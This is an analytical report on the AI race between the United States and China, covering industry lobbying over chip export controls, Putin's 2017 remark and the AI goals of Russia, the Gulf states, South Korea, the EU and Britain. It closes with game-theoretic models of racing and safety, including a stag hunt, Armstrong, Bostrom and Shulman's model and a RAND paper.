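Anthropic and Nvidia both argued that the United States should stay ahead of China, but they asked for opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed an "entente" of allied democracies that would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Under his plan, authoritarian countries could share the economic benefits if they became democracies, and would otherwise face a stronger military alliance.

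Nvidia replied that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Its case depends on Chinese developers switching to Huawei's chips when they can't buy American ones. Huawei would then earn money to improve its products, and programmers would write their software for Chinese hardware. Amodei was more concerned with the near term, since a Chinese laboratory with fewer good chips can train fewer powerful models this year.

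Each company's position also suits its business. Anthropic competes with Chinese model developers, who would be weaker without good chips, while Nvidia sells the chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars in inventory when the American government began to require export licences for its H20 chip in 2025. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed stricter controls. Even so, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 of the need to "slow geopolitical rivals", according to Rendall and colleagues.

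Neither company has clearly won. Under the 2026 rules that The Fulcrum describes, Nvidia can't sell China its best chips but may sell the H200 if the government approves and the buyer has no military or intelligence use for it. The H200 has about a tenth of the power of the best American chips, which Anthropic can see as a success, but six times that of the best chip available in China, which it can see as a failure. Congress has been moving toward Anthropic's position. In April 2026 a House committee advanced several export control bills, and another bill would make companies verify where their chips are, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*.

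An official who accepts that America must stay ahead still has to choose between these policies, and that choice depends on how fast Chinese chipmakers would improve without American competition.

### Interests on both sides

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that many prominent promoters of the race story "stand to benefit from it directly". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he added that the real race to AGI was mostly among American companies, "run against each other". If he is right, a company that asks for help against China may mainly want help against its American competitors.

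But self-interested claims can be true. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to exaggerate Chinese competition in 2018, yet TikTok became one of his company's most serious rivals. A speaker's interest is a good reason to check a claim like Wang's about spending, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

It is also hard to separate self-interest from belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival" was at stake in the contest with China. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He has profited from the idea, but someone who sincerely expected a huge build-out of AI would probably make the same investments. Guancha's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian article, reports a similar mix of selfish motives and deeply held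 hawkish views on China across the industry.

Other advocates had no chips or models to sell. Jason Matheny, for example, studied threats to human survival at Oxford before he worked on AI policy in Washington. A review by He and Heeks of academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war" found that state actors and policy pundits were largely responsible for the idea, because they saw AI's military uses as vital to national security. He and Heeks also report the criticism that the idea serves technology firms and defence contractors. The two accounts are compatible, since companies can profit from the idea even if they didn't create it.

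The critics have funders too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the article's author works. The same foundation funded CSET and RAND, two research organizations that helped shape Biden's policy of withholding chips. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation has therefore funded both people who pressed for a tougher line on China and a journalist who criticizes the race story. It probably did not dictate the article's conclusion, but the critics are less independent of the dispute than a reader might assume.

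### Influence on decisions

Samm Sacks told Transformer that "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done" was "an open secret" in Washington. The Senate vote on state laws shows this is an exaggeration. There is good evidence that politicians adopted the language, but less evidence that it changed their decisions.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, grouped statements by theme from 15 hours of testimony at six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. She found that senators took up what she calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests, but her examples don't establish who influenced whom. She quotes Senator Chris Coons on AI and the "Chinese system" from the first hearing, whereas the Nvidia executive she quotes on "preserving the U.S. lead" testified at the third, and the company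 head who warned against copying Chinese regulation testified at the fifth. Coons could have got the idea from many places, including the national security commission that Schmidt chaired.

Companies were probably not the main force behind the chip controls of October 2022, the most important policy that Transformer connects to the race story. According to a WIRED report that the article cites, several people with ties to CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, did the key work. Nvidia was the American company with the most to lose from the controls.

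Appointments may matter more than advertisements. Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, is now an under secretary of state. He has advised the head of Palantir, a large defence software company. People with these backgrounds would probably have favoured much of the industry's agenda even without further arguments about China. Trump could also have chosen them because he already agreed with them.

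The government has sometimes acted against a leading American developer despite the race with China. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models, according to the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group. In June the Commerce Department forced the company to shut down its two most capable models worldwide, three days after their launch. Officials would probably have done neither if they judged every decision by its effect on the race.

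By September 2026 politicians were using the argument against the companies. When a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Amodei, who had called for the slowdown, was in a weak position to object because he had said that America could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed.

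## Leadership goals of Russia, the Gulf states, South Korea and Europe

In September 2017, six weeks after China published its AI plan, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Governments in the Gulf, South Korea and Europe have since set leadership goals in much milder language and often backed them with far more money. Ambitious words alone are not enough to alarm other countries. If they were, Russia would have caused the most lasting alarm, and these other governments would have caused at least some.

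| Government | Main statement | Goal | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Strategy of October 2019, revised February 2024 | Join "the group of world leaders"; the strategy runs to 2030 | No overall budget; companies are to invest 850 billion rubles a year by 2030 |
| United Arab Emirates | National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 | Become a world leader in AI by 2031 | No overall budget |
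| Saudi Arabia | Data and AI strategy of October 2020 | Rank in the top 15 countries for AI by 2030 | Aims to attract 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) |
| South Korea | Presidential pledges of 2024 and 2025 | Become one of the top three AI powers, originally by 2027 | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) in the 2026 budget |
| European Union | AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Become a global leader in AI; no date | Aims to mobilize €200 billion, mostly private |
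| Britain | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Be "an AI maker, not an AI taker"; expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 | £2 billion of public money |

### Putin's remark to students

Putin spoke on September 1, 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at a careers event in Yaroslavl, northeast of Moscow. Organizers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). The audience saw videos about nuclear icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine. In his opening remarks, Putin urged the students to choose a profession early and admitted that some countries, which he called competitors and not enemies, had better technology than Russia. He mentioned AI only later in the event.

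Vladimir Putin said that AI brought huge opportunities and threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever took the lead in it "will be the ruler of the world", in the translation of the Associated Press' *Putin* (2017). He added that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". He also promised that if Russia took the lead, it would share its knowledge with the whole world, "the same way we share our nuclear technologies today" (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017).

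Putin was therefore predicting what the leader in AI would gain, and he did not promise that the leader would be Russia. The comparison with nuclear technology is only partly reassuring, because Russia sells reactors abroad under contracts that can tie a customer to Russian fuel and engineers for decades, and it doesn't share its nuclear weapons. A foreign government could reasonably have expected Russia to treat AI the same way.

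### How the sentence spread

The Associated Press ran the headline "Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world". Three days later, Elon Musk called national competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of WW3 imo" (Fortune, 2017). Musk named China before Russia, so he was reacting to more than Putin. Meyer noted the same day that "some more excitable outlets" had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world with AI, though Putin hadn't said that.

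Levine (2017) wrote in *Russia, AI, and the future of war* that by September 10, Putin's lines about monopoly and sharing had been "lost in the din". Levine cited a report from Harvard's Belfer Center that attributed this to Putin's recent record of shaking the foundations of the West. Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the report and would later study China's strategy, told Levine that there was much to fear from Russia because AI-enhanced warfare would play to its strengths. Readers were judging Putin as much as his words, since Russia had annexed Crimea three years earlier and interfered in the American election the year before. A Canadian prime minister could probably have said the same thing at a school without attracting attention abroad.

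The sentence soon became a standard way to introduce discussions of an AI arms race. CNAS's *National Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) put it next to Musk's warning and raised the question of whether such a race was coming. The article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) opens with a longer quotation that includes the remark about opportunities and threats but ends at "the ruler of the world", leaving out the reassuring part that comes next.

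Putin's sentence also reached Congress through the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), which cited it as evidence that he had "publicly announced Russia's intent to pursue AI technologies". The passage comes straight after one on China's 2017 plan, so a member of Congress would have seen two rivals apparently announcing the same ambition within weeks, even though China's plan was a cabinet document sent to every ministry and Putin was commenting to teenagers.

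The Congressional Research Service's November 2020 edition still used Putin's sentence in this way, although Russia had published an AI strategy a year earlier. The footnote cites a magazine article about a "new global arms race" rather than a Russian text, and dates the article more than three weeks before Putin spoke. In July 2026 the sentence was still the subject of a headline, *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

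On November 26, 2026, Putin spoke at AI Journey, an annual conference run by the state-controlled bank Sber. According to the Russian news site Infox (2026), he again warned that the countries that led in AI would become masters of the world, and said he had been making this point for ten years, though it had been nine. But according to the headline of a Turkish report on the same conference, Haberler's *Putin, Moskova'da AI sahipliğinin dünyaya hükmetmeyi garantilemediğini söyledi* (2026), Putin said that possessing AI does not guarantee ruling the world.

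Both reports could be accurate. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports him as saying that the latest generation of AI doesn't guarantee technological superiority, because people and AI also have to work well together. He could believe that and still expect the leading country to dominate. But a foreign official who saw only the Russian headline would get nearly the opposite impression from an official who saw only the Turkish headline.

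### Russia's strategies of 2019 and 2024

Russia's first national AI strategy, which Putin approved on October 10, 2019, is much more modest than his remark. In the Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), the government claimed that Russia had "considerable potential for becoming an international leader" and described the strategy as necessary for joining "the group of world leaders". A sentence about the country's goals lists leading positions in AI last, after living standards, national security and a competitive economy.

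The evidence for this potential was mostly about education. Russian teams often won international competitions in mathematics and computing, and Russia was among the top ten countries for papers in physics, mathematics and chemistry. The drafters also complained that a few leading companies or countries were building barriers to keep others out of the AI market, much as Chinese officials have complained about Washington. Putin instructed the government to find money in each year's budget but did not specify an amount.

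The strategy also covers general AI, which it calls "strong" AI, in more detail than China's 2017 plan does. It lists strong AI among the aims of advanced research and warns that it could have harmful social consequences. Foreign readers paid much less attention to this than to the remark about ruling the world. CSET (2019) summarized the strategy's plans for research, data and skilled workers, along with its principles, which include technological sovereignty (less dependence on foreign technology). The Carnegie Endowment (2020) thought Russia had "no chance" of catching up with the United States and China but could become a serious player and lead in some areas.

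Putin signed a revised AI strategy in February 2024, with about 40 pages of changes. According to the state news agency TASS, the new text describes shortages of computing power, skilled people and innovative research, and attributes some of them to "unfriendly" countries. By 2030, the strategy aims to increase the annual market for AI services from 12 billion to 60 billion rubles (about $650 million) and the number of AI graduates from about 3,000 to 15,500 a year. It also aims to raise the share of citizens who trust AI from 55% to at least 80%.

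Russia's AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and does not present Russia as a competitor in frontier research, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The target for national computing capacity is one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, by 2030, up from 0.073. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, can reach one exaflop in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, though it would take about 15,000 in the more exact arithmetic of scientific computing. American companies order far more chips than that every year.

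Putin's language stayed ambitious even as the strategy became more modest. In a December 2024 speech quoted in Plekhanov University's *About the Forum*, he said that Russia "must become a global leader" in creating and applying AI. Verdict, a technology news site, quotes him as wanting Russia to compete "on equal terms in the global race to create strong artificial intelligence". It also reports that officials expect AI to add 11.2 trillion rubles to the economy by 2030, up from 0.2 trillion in 2023.

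### Russia's actual standing

The Moscow Times (2024) reported that the Russian government had set aside 5.2 billion rubles (about $57 million) for AI research in 2024, and wrote that Russia could not hope to match its rivals' spending. An inside source told RFE/RL (2025) that Sber had acquired around 9,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, since February 2022, though RFE/RL could not confirm the number. By comparison, Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024 alone.

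A Wall Street Journal article from late 2025, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, gives the fullest account of Russia's decline in AI. Russia ranked 28th of 36 countries in Stanford University's index of national AI strength. The best Russian model came 25th in a ranking by users writing in Russian, behind old versions of ChatGPT. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan stopped selling it advanced chips, and its imports of AI chips fell by 84%. At least 100,000 technology workers left Russia that year and didn't come back.

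A government-linked centre at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. In July 2026 the Russian parliament passed a law on "sovereign" AI, but bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) found that almost all major Russian systems were built on foreign models. The Indian think tank Gateway House gives Russia more credit, for work such as a medical AI platform that serves 2,000 hospitals, but also concludes that Russia isn't a contender at the American or Chinese level.

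Sanctions only partly explain Russia's weak position in AI. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) blames weak property rights and the lack of independent courts, which make founders prefer to build their companies elsewhere. He recalls Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science, telling Russian executives and officials at a 2016 panel that they wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning new technology without the political and legal conditions that produce it.

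Russia's military AI can be dangerous even though the country is weak in AI models. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers who took apart captured Russian V2U attack drones found no equipment for an operator to control them, but enough computing power for the drones to choose targets themselves. CSIS concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Russian engineers build such systems by adapting open models from America, France and China, and more than half the AI-related parts in the drones CSIS examined came from companies based in the United States.

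Allen's 2017 warning that AI-enhanced warfare would suit Russia has therefore held up much better than the idea that Russia might lead the world in AI. Most foreign analysts now dismiss Russia's ambition to lead but consider its drones dangerous. It is also hard to name an American policy caused by Putin's remark about AI to students in Yaroslavl. Washington cut off Russia's chip supply because Russia invaded Ukraine, and would surely have done so without the remark.

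### The Emirati and Saudi goals

The United Arab Emirates announced its first AI strategy in October 2017 and appointed Omar Al Olama as the world's first minister for AI. Its later strategy for 2031 aims to make the country a world leader in AI by attracting talent and using the technology in government, energy, logistics, tourism and health care. According to the strategy, AI could add up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) to the economy. The country already leads in adoption, with a larger share of its working-age population using AI than any other country in Microsoft's figures.

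Saudi Arabia's strategy, published in October 2020, unusually sets goals as places in rankings. By 2030 it aims to be in the top 15 for AI, the top 10 for open data and the top 20 for research papers in these fields, and to have trained 20,000 specialists. Saudi Arabia ranked 14th in the 2024 edition of an index by the British media company Tortoise, so by that measure it met the first goal six years early. Part of its score reflects its announcements, because the index gives credit for having a government strategy, a category in which Saudi Arabia came first.

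Saudi Arabia then set a more ambitious goal. In May 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, a state-owned AI company. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he wanted it to be the world's third-largest AI provider, behind the United States and China.

American officials worried that chips or technology sold to the Gulf might end up helping China, but showed little concern about these ambitions themselves. They were most suspicious of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 because of its alleged links to Chinese military companies and to Huawei. G42 denied the links.

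A Gulf company could help China by reselling chips, or by keeping them and renting out their computing power over the internet to a Chinese developer. Renting is harder to stop because no chip crosses a border and the customer may use a company registered elsewhere. In 2023 the Biden administration began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under a security agreement backed by the US and Emirati governments.

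Trump's officials responded to the same worry by selling more chips with conditions attached. They dropped Biden's planned limits in May 2025. Trump visited the region that month, and in Abu Dhabi he and the Emirati president announced a data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

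David Sacks argued that smuggling would be easy to detect because AI servers are huge and an inspector could visit the data centre and count them. Counting would reveal resale, but not who was using the servers remotely. Approvals were slower than the May announcement implied. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 the Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and minerals. The group is a project of Jacob Helberg, who said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI.

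The United Arab Emirates kept the same goal for 2031 while American policy moved from suspicion to partnership. During that time, the company's relationship with Huawei and the administration's view of exports changed. If the United States had been reacting to the Gulf states' wish to lead, it should have become more worried as they acquired the means to do so.

### South Korea's bid for third place

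In September 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol set a goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027. Yoon lost office in 2025 after declaring martial law, but his successor and opponent, Lee Jae-myung, kept the top-three goal and promised 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) in public and private investment. Lee's government roughly tripled AI spending in the 2026 budget, to around 10 trillion won.

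The biggest step towards the goal came in October 2025, when Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips. The government was to receive about 50,000, the internet company Naver 60,000, and Samsung, SK and Hyundai up to 50,000 each. The total was almost thirty times what Sber had reportedly acquired in three years.

The government is also funding a home-grown language model through a contest that eliminates teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's cloud business, one of the favourites, because its entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The decision suggests that the judges valued independence as well as rank.

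The Stanford index that ranked Russia 28th ranked South Korea fourth, after the United States, China and India. South Korea's goal of reaching third place is therefore believable, but the country would have to overtake India, and Humain is also aiming for third place.

Foreign reactions to the South Korean goal were mostly commercial. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which was selling the equipment, said that Korea could produce and export intelligence, as it had ships, cars and chips. The United States signed a technology agreement with South Korea in the same week as the chip announcement, and the two countries promised to cooperate on AI exports and standards. Xi Jinping was in South Korea that week for a summit of Pacific countries, where he promoted China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

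Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly treated South Korea's goal of third place as a threat. South Korea is an American ally that hosts American troops, and both superpowers want its business because it makes most of the advanced memory that AI chips need. American officials also have little to fear from a goal that leaves room for the United States to be first. China might have more reason to worry, because a strong South Korean AI industry running on Nvidia's chips would help spread American technology in Asia. But Chinese companies also buy Korean memory, and Beijing would have gained nothing from a public quarrel about a slogan.

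### The EU and "global leadership"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over and that "global leadership is still up for grabs". Two months later, the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan. The plan's goals are to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers, and build up to five "gigafactories", which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

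The headline figure of €200 billion needs the same care as the figures for the Chinese guidance funds. A group of companies and investors said they would put €150 billion into European AI over five years, and the Commission hopes to mobilize the other €50 billion, including €20 billion for the gigafactories. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories from 16 countries, though these don't commit a company to build anything. In January 2026 EU governments approved a change in the law so that the Union could help pay for the gigafactories.

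The Trump administration objected to European regulation but saw Europe's plan to fill gigafactories with chips mostly as a large sale for Nvidia. At the same summit in Paris, Vice President Vance complained about the burden that EU laws on privacy and online content put on American companies. He didn't object to Europe building AI, and said the United States wanted to work with it. In a joint trade statement that August, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and would adopt American security standards to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

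A buyer and a seller can understand the same goal differently. The European Commission describes its plan partly as a way to depend less on foreign technology. If most of the chips come from one American company, the EU will own more data centres but still need the US government's permission to buy chips for them.

Beijing has generally welcomed European independence, at least where it means independence from the United States. China and the EU both signed the Paris summit declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. China's complaints have been about losing business. At a summit in July 2025, Xi told EU leaders that building walls would not make Europe more competitive. He was talking about trade in general, and no prominent Chinese official seems to have singled out the AI plan as a danger. China might welcome a European AI industry that competed with OpenAI, though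 it would have a commercial problem if that industry excluded Huawei.

### Britain's action plan

The British government published its AI plan in January 2025 and agreed to act on all 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Britain could become one of the great AI superpowers, a bigger claim than any in Korea's plans. The plan's measurable target is more modest, to have twenty times as much public computing capacity for AI by 2030. The Treasury put £2 billion towards the plan in June 2025. In July, Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, came fully into service.

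Stanford's index ranked Britain fifth, just behind South Korea, so the word "superpower" overstated its position. The United States responded during Trump's state visit in September 2025 by signing a technology agreement with Britain, and American companies promised £31 billion for British data centres and research, about fifteen times what the Treasury had committed. Microsoft and other American companies would therefore own much of the computing that Starmer hoped would make Britain an AI maker.

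In December 2025 the Trump administration suspended work on its agreement with Britain because it was unhappy with British positions on trade, including food standards and a tax on large technology companies. Like the quarrel with Brussels, this dispute was about market access. Chinese officials seem to have made almost no comment on the British plan.

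## When a stated goal leads to a race

Prominent Americans compared China's promise to become the world's "primary AI innovation center" to Sputnik, but Beijing hardly commented when Britain promised to become an AI superpower. A foreign government's existing beliefs about the country making the promise explain much more of this difference than the stated ambition does. Those beliefs can sometimes decide whether two countries race.

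### The cases compared

| Goal and main foreign reader | Wording | Capability behind it | Relation | Match between reading and text | Policy that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017, read in Washington | "Primary" (or "major") innovation centre by 2030 | Strong in applications, weak in chips | Rivals | Poor: "world-leading" became "dominate" | Arguments for more AI spending; one sentence in the 2022 chip rule |
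| China, 2025–26, read in Washington | Wide use of AI; no world ranking | Models close to the best American ones | Rivals | Mixed: some saw a race to general AI, others saw adoption | New export control bills, but also sales of H200 chips |
| United States, 2019–26, read in Beijing | "Leadership", then "dominance" | The strongest models and chips | Rivals | Good on the wish to lead, poor on a single plan behind it | Pressure to avoid some Nvidia chips; more support for Chinese ones |
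| Russia, 2017, read in the West | The leader in AI will be "the ruler of the world" | Weak models, dangerous drones | Hostile | Poor: a prediction became a plan | None clearly due to the remark |
| Emirates and Saudi Arabia, read in Washington | World leader by 2031; top 15 by 2030 | Money, energy and imported chips | American partners with ties to China | Good | Chip licences, then large sales with conditions |
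| South Korea, read in Washington and Beijing | One of the top three | Advanced memory chips; fourth in Stanford's index | American ally that trades with China | Good | Chip sales and a technology agreement |
| EU and Britain, read in Washington | "Global leader"; "AI maker" | Growing, but reliant on American chips | Allies with trade disputes | Good | Chip sales; quarrels over trade |

The relation between two governments is the best predictor of whether one will be alarmed by the other's AI goal. Every goal that caused real alarm came from a country that the alarmed government already considered a rival or an enemy. Wording is a poor predictor, since Keir Starmer's talk of AI superpowers was at least as boastful as anything in the Chinese plan but did not cause similar alarm. Alarmed governments also tended to misread the goals, but the misreading may be a result of distrust rather than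 a separate cause of alarm. American officials, for example, had little reason to exaggerate the goal of South Korea, an ally.

Changes over time are better evidence than comparisons between countries. American policy towards the United Arab Emirates softened although the Emirati goal stayed the same. China's language became milder between 2017 and 2026, but the American and Chinese governments remained rivals, Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones, and Congress kept working on export controls.

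Capability probably comes second, because it affects what alarms people and for how long. In Russia's case, the lasting worry is about drones.

The seven cases in the table are limited evidence. The United States and China are the only pair with both a deep rivalry and strong AI on each side, so the
 table can't separate the effects of the two factors. No friendly country is as capable as China, so there is no direct comparison. In the closest precedent, however, commercial rivalry with an ally was enough to cause alarm. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year state project to build "fifth generation" computers for AI. The Pentagon's research agency started a large AI programme of its own the next year, and Americans who wanted more spending cited the Japanese project.

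The sample is also biased because it includes only governments that announced a goal. The US government is among those interpreting the goal in six of the seven rows, so a pattern specific to American politics could easily look like a general rule.

### Holding back or racing

A simple game shows how alarm could turn into a race. Two countries each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for very powerful AI or hold back. Each number measures how good an outcome is for the country choosing, and the same numbers apply from the rival's side.

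| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival races. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, or 4 − 4*p*, on average. Racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding back is better when 4 − 4*p* is more than 3 − *p*, which is true when *p* is below one third. At a 20% chance, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. At 50%, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5.

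Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, because each country wants to do whatever the other does.

A mistake can therefore move both countries from the good outcome to the bad one. If the first country wrongly concludes that the second is racing, it starts to race too. The second had wanted to hold back, but against a racing rival it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it also races. Both end up with 2 instead of 4. Officials in the first country now see a rival that is racing, and they may never learn that their own mistake started the race.

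If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5 − 3*p*, which beats the 4 − 4*p* from holding back by 1 + *p*. That difference is positive whatever the rival does. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing although both would prefer that neither did. Reassurance no longer helps, because a government that was certain its rival would hold back would still race, to get 5 instead of 4.

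In that game, only a change in the payoffs can prevent a race. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would turn the game back into a stag hunt, provided both sides expected the racer to incur it. Patell and Guest propose "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to use an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. If such a guarantee worked, it would reduce both what a country could gain by racing alone and what its rival could lose.

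The fear of losing matters too, even in a stag hunt. If holding back while the rival races is worth −4 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner could dominate the loser permanently, the threshold falls from one third to one seventh. A government that saw a 20% chance that its rival was racing would then race even without an announcement.

### What an announcement should change

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is racing, and that 90% of racing countries would announce a leadership goal. The rival then announces one. How much the government should raise its estimate depends on what share of non-racing countries would make the same announcement.

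Out of 100 possible rivals, 20 are racing, and 18 of those announce a goal. If 60% of the other 80 also announce one, that adds 48 countries. Only 18 of the 66 announcers are racing, so an announcement raises the government's belief that a rival is racing from 20% to about 27%. This is below the threshold of one third, so the government should still hold back in the first game. If it assumes instead that only 30% of non-racers announce a goal, 18 of 42 announcers are racing. Its belief then rises to about 43%, which is above the threshold, so it races.

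Two officials could therefore read the same accurate translation, start from the same suspicion, and recommend opposite policies. The announcement is enough to start a race only if fewer than 45% of non-racing countries would announce such a goal.

Nobody knows what share of governments that aren't racing to build general AI announce AI leadership goals anyway, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Governments announce goals to motivate officials, attract investors, impress voters and gain prestige. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study of the Space Race that found prestige helped drive technological competition between countries. South Korea, Britain and the Gulf states all announced goals without trying to beat the superpowers to general AI. These examples aren't enough to calculate the share, because a proper count would also include non-racing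 governments that announced no goal.

The same words from an ally cause little trouble because the reader starts out thinking the ally is unlikely to be racing. If the reader initially puts the chance that South Korea is racing at 5%, even the more suspicious assumption raises it only to about 14%.

Better evidence can also lower suspicion again. Suppose a country that has announced a goal then lets foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, and suppose 60% of non-racers would allow this but only 10% of racers would. The suspicious reader's belief that the country is racing falls from 43% to about 11%. Patell and Guest similarly argue that the United States might not have to convince an adversary completely to avoid a preventive war, because enough added confidence could keep the adversary from attacking.

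None of these percentages is an estimate for a real government. The 90% is especially doubtful, since a country that was racing might prefer to keep quiet about it. If racers and non-racers were equally likely to announce a goal, the announcement would not help anyone tell them apart.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. It assumes that several teams have already decided to race to build the first powerful AI, and examines how much safety each would give up to win.

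Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

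When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Setting μ to 1 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
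| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, less enmity always reduces the risk of a disaster. This fits the finding that relations between governments matter more than the wording of their goals, though the model does not cover how alarmed governments are.

More surprisingly, disaster is more likely when the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader's level of safety then depends on the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because a higher level could let the second team win. The closest races are therefore the most dangerous, which is worrying now that Chinese and American models are so close.

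The information in the model is about capability, while the reassuring information in the earlier example was about whether the rival was racing at all. The model is therefore not a clear argument against inspections. A real inspection would probably reveal both kinds of information, since someone who checks that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model also learns how much computing power it has.

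Armstrong and colleagues show what a race might do to safety once it has begun. Every team in their model has to compete, so they can't show whether an announcement starts a race.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two identical countries. Each country chooses either a normal pace towards AGI or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them will reach AGI first.

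The winner receives *A* and the other country receives *B*. If both go at the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the extra expected prize from accelerating alone, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is greater than the shared cost, *c*. If *c* is greater, they are in what the paper calls a coordination game, where both going slowly is as stable as both accelerating, and better for both countries.

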